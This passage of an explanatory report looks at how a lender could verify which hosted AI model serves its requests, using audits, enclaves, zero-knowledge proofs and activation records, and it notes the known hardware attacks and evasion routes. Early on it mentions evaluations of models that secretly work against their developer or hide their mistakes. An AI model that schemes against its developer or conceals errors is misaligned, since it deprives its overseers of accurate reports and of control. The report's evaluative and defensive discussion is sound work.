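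These evaluators mostly study severe risks. METR's first report from inside Anthropic is about the pace of AI research, and SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic says about chemical and biological weapons. Apollo's work at OpenAI is about whether models might secretly work against their developer. None of these evaluators is checking, for example, whether a model follows a refund policy on late fees.

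The reviews may still help the lender judge whether to trust the developer's other statements. If METR finds that a developer drew a confident conclusion from a small survey, the lender has reason to check the sample sizes in that developer's system card more carefully. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss an important kind of misbehaviour, the lender can add cases of that kind to its own tests.

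Some of the misbehaviour, such as a tendency to hide mistakes, could also affect complaints. If METR found that tendency in OpenAI's training run and OpenAI fixed it before release, borrowers would benefit even if the lender never heard about it. But OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the lender couldn't infer from a good result how the finished product behaves.

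The lender gains almost no assurance about how its data is handled. Anthropic doesn't give METR's evaluators access to customer data, which keeps borrowers' letters private from them but also prevents METR from sampling the letters to check whether Anthropic deleted them on time. The lender still needs a security auditor whose scope includes that check.

Accenture may eventually come closest to answering the lender's questions about whether a model is fit for its use. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will bring its understanding of how businesses use AI to the evaluations. If Accenture tested models on ordinary office work and published the error rates, the lender could compare them with its own results. But Anthropic is paying for the work, so the lender should first ask whether Accenture can publish a bad result without Anthropic's approval.

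## Can a hosted model be verified without revealing its weights?

Even if an independent auditor publishes a favourable report on a hosted model, the lender can't tell whether the model behind the API is the one the auditor tested. Cryptography offers a way to check without showing the weights to any outsider. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and the provider proves that its service is running weights with that fingerprint. The provider has to agree to take part.

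The fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, is a short string calculated from a file using a standard formula. Changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash, or how to work back from the hash to the weights.

### An audit that customers can check

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete scheme of this kind. It uses enclaves, parts of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. For the lender, it would work as follows.

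1. An enclave starts from published software and creates a key for receiving encrypted files. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and the key. This is remote attestation.
2. The developer checks the statement and sends the enclave its encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with its test program and questions. Neither can see the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the test. It then publishes a signed record in a public log, containing the hash of the weights, the hashes of the test program and questions, and the score.
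4. To serve customers, the provider loads the weights into a new enclave, which calculates their hash and stops if it doesn't match the log.
5. The lender's software checks the new enclave's statement against the hardware maker's public key, the list of approved software and the log. Only then does it send an encrypted complaint letter.
6. The enclave returns a proposed outcome with a signature covering

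$$H(M)\,\|\,p\,\|\,x\,\|\,R,$$

where $H(M)$ is the hash of the weights, $p$ is the prompt, $x$ is the answer, $R$ is the audit score, and $\|$ joins them together. If a borrower later disputed a rejection, the lender could show which model had proposed it and how that model had scored.

| Party | What it no longer has to take on trust | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The provider's word about which model is running | The hardware maker, the published enclave software and the quality of the auditor's test |
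| Developer | That the auditor and the hosting company won't copy the weights | The hardware, to keep the weights secret |
| Auditor | That the developer won't see the questions and train on them | The hardware, to keep the questions secret and report the right score |

Running every step on hardware from several makers would let each party choose which maker to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this would make the weights and questions less secure, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose them. The scheme also can't stop a customer from extracting information about the weights through the model's answers.

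Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, the chip that normally runs these models. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its test on ordinary processors without an enclave.

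The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on the knowledge test MMLU and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Under the scheme, an enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, so the auditor could test the copy while the provider served the original. The certificate would be accurate, but the score would be for a model the lender wasn't using.

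### Secure hardware on current chips

Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection from the CPU to the GPU, so large models no longer have to run on slow hardware. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the mode reduced throughput on the H100 by 4% to 8%, and that the reduction was smaller with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports similar results for the H200.

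*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing on the newer B200 reduces performance by 1% to 3% on well-configured systems but by 30% to 40% on standard software. Much of the avoidable loss comes from sending instructions from the processor to the GPU, because encryption raises the time to send each one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulation that needed about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions in advance reduced the slowdown to 4%.

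Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

Security is the more serious concern, because the provider owns the machine that is supposed to keep the provider out. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks on earlier hardware. One, from 2021, exploited patterns in the encrypted memory of AMD processors. Another, from 2024, used malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its work. BadRAM, from 2025, made two memory addresses refer to the same memory location. An attestation identifies the machine's firmware as well as its software, so customers can reject machines with known flaws, but they remain exposed to undisclosed ones.

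The lender also needs to know what the approved software does. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust defence against model swaps, but say it requires open-source serving software and a way to check model hashes. A provider that wanted to keep its software secret could let an auditor inspect it and publish only its hash, but the lender would then be relying on the auditor again.

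### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender check an answer without trusting the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The provider then proves that running the model with those weights on the lender's prompt produces the answer the lender received. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

Checking such a proof can be far quicker than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that $C = AB$, a checker can choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

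$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

If $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, and the test takes much less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. Proof systems for language models use a more elaborate version that requires the checker to have only commitments to the matrices. For steps that aren't simple multiplication or addition, the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table.

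Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, were the first to do this for a model with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 13B. Committing to the weights took 986 seconds but only had to be done once. Proving the model's calculation on 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, and checking the proof took 3.95 seconds.

Later papers have made zkLLM look much slower than it is. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, mistake the 986 seconds for proving time and the 803 seconds for checking time. They also treat both as per-token times, and so estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove. *DiFR* (2025) repeats the 23-day figure.

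Proofs became much faster in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The FlashProve figures below come from that comparison, and its proving time is calculated from the reported speed of 111 tokens a second.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
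| Text processed | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | A batch of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time | 803 seconds on one A100 | 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 | About 220 seconds on one H100 |
| Proof size | 188 kB | About 141 MB | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proofs for all 200,000 of the lender's monthly requests would cost $12,800, but it could ask for proofs of 1,000 requests, chosen at random after it received the answers, for $64. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of requests, the lender would almost certainly catch it, and even at 0.1% it would have a 63% chance of doing so. However, Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable isn't suitable for closed models.

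FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each answer. By default, each proof checks only the most likely next token after a passage. It doesn't check the random sampling normally used to choose tokens, and the system would accept an answer that the provider had cut short. A single commitment to the weights can support at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit, but the encoded weights need about 32 bytes per parameter, or almost 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

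Another approach is to prove only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) split Llama 2 70B's calculation into 163 chunks, had the provider commit to all the results, and then proved five chunks, three of them chosen at random. If a provider altered a single chunk, the random sample would have only about a 2% chance of including it. The proofs took 1,259 seconds for a text of at most eight tokens. The calculation itself took 97.4% of the total time, which implies more than 12 hours.

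Proofs also require the provider to serve a slightly different model. Because ordinary calculations vary slightly from run to run, Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B to whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. The converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. An auditor would have to test the converted model, since customers would be using it.

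### Commitments to intermediate calculations

TOPLOC needs much less computation because it doesn't prove the whole calculation. The provider keeps a small record of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, and a checker later tries to reproduce them.

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. Large values are the least affected by rounding.
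2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and stores the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes.
3. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time.
4. The checker compares its own activations with the record. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much.

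When the provider and checker used the same model and prompt on different hardware or software, at most 28 exponents differed. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, but they chose the cut-offs using data from some of the same experiments, so new cases might be harder to classify. If the lender's answers averaged 300 tokens, the records for 200,000 requests would take up less than 600 MB.

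Developers have used TOPLOC outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers that the project didn't control. Checkers tested randomly chosen batches of work from these computers, and operators were rewarded for valid batches and penalised for invalid ones. Because operators couldn't predict which batches would be tested, they had a reason to do all the work honestly.

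TOPLOC's main limitation for a customer of a closed model is that the checker needs the weights. The lender would have to send its records to an auditor with access to those weights. A dishonest provider could also write the answer with a cheaper model, then run it through the promised model to produce valid records. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this and may miss small changes to the weights.

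*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check parts of a calculation without giving the checker the whole model. Committing to the full calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking one path through it took 12.44 milliseconds. But each proof includes the weights along the path it checks, so repeated checks would reveal more of the model.

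These checks of the model's calculations don't establish that the bill is right. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes overbilling as a more severe threat than model swaps because it leaves no trace in the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a method in which the provider builds a tree of fingerprints from its hidden reasoning tokens so that a checker can verify the token count. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of false reports in tests, but it can't confirm that the promised model generated the tokens.

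### What a proof of identity leaves open

Even a perfect proof that the audited model is the one running doesn't show that the audit was any good. The auditor might have asked 500 easy questions, or tested only for toxic language, as one of the benchmarks in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype did. The lender could then have cryptographic proof that its model had passed a test with no bearing on refunds. An enclave also can't make up for an auditor's lack of independence.

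The hash of the weights covers only part of what determines an answer. The faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in the routing, the server settings and a compiler, and the hash could have stayed the same throughout. An attestation that also covers the serving software and its settings would reveal more changes, but it would still be valid if the software already had a bug when the auditor approved it. The hash also doesn't cover the lender's own instructions or refund policy.

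Proof of identity would make the lender's own tests more useful, even without an outside auditor. The lender could record the hashes of the weights and serving software when it tested the model on old complaints. As long as the hashes stayed the same, it would know that the provider hadn't updated the model. If a hash changed, it would know to repeat the tests. Comparing hashes would be more reliable than looking for changes in samples of answers.

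Enclaves could also help keep borrowers' letters private. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each session starts with empty memory and the enclave has no permanent storage, so the provider can't read or keep the letters unless the hardware fails. But a provider that keeps flagged requests for safety reviewers would have to build an exception into the published software.

Neither attestation nor a proof of inference shows whether the training data were lawful. A proof of how the developer trained the model might help, but Sun and colleagues think training large language models may be too complex for such proofs to be practical.

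### Who can use these methods

The lender can't adopt any of the strongest protections on its own. In their review of 120 studies, Zhou and colleagues found ten cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider, and all ten needed the provider's cooperation. Eight run the model on encrypted or divided data so that the provider never sees the prompt. Researchers had demonstrated only two of these eight on models with at least seven billion parameters, and one took about five minutes per token. The remaining two protections are Nvidia's confidential mode and zkLLM.

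Zhou and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2026, so they didn't cover Sable or FlashProve. But these newer systems don't change the finding, because the provider still has to generate the proofs.

Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens the provider should have billed. Their comparison didn't include financial rules such as DORA. *NanoZK* (2026) describes model swaps today as "deterred only contractually".

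Some companies already use attestation in commercial services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, cited by Zhou and colleagues, combines hardware attestation with published software and keeps no data after a request. Anthropic has built FlashProve, but the results Solberg reports are for Meta's openly available Llama 4 Maverick, not Claude. Standard contracts don't give customers a right to such proof, so a lender that wants it has to negotiate for it.

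If a service advertises "confidential" or "attested" AI, a lender should check what the attestation covers. It might cover the processor but not the GPU, or the serving software but not the weights. The lender's own software should also check each attestation, because otherwise the lender is relying on the provider's report that the check succeeded.

### Why providers hesitate

Even Sable multiplies the computing time by more than 40, which is a good reason not to prove every answer. Overhead is a much weaker objection to random proofs or secure hardware, at least where providers can keep it to the 1% to 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured.

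Providers also worry about secrecy. zkLLM hides the weights but assumes the model's architecture is public, and many developers keep it secret. Anthropic, for example, withholds it even from the METR evaluators working inside the company. *IMMACULATE* therefore treats keeping the architecture confidential as a basic requirement for auditing hosted models. Enclaves suit these developers better, but a hardware flaw could expose the model, their most valuable asset.

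The engineering objections may be the hardest to overcome. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip needs attestation to work on all of them. Every software update produces a new hash, and customers must update their systems to accept it. Confidential mode also disables some tools that engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, so faults like those in Claude could take longer to diagnose. Providers could limit this disruption by first offering attestation as a separate service, with a fixed model version and fewer updates, to customers willing to pay more.
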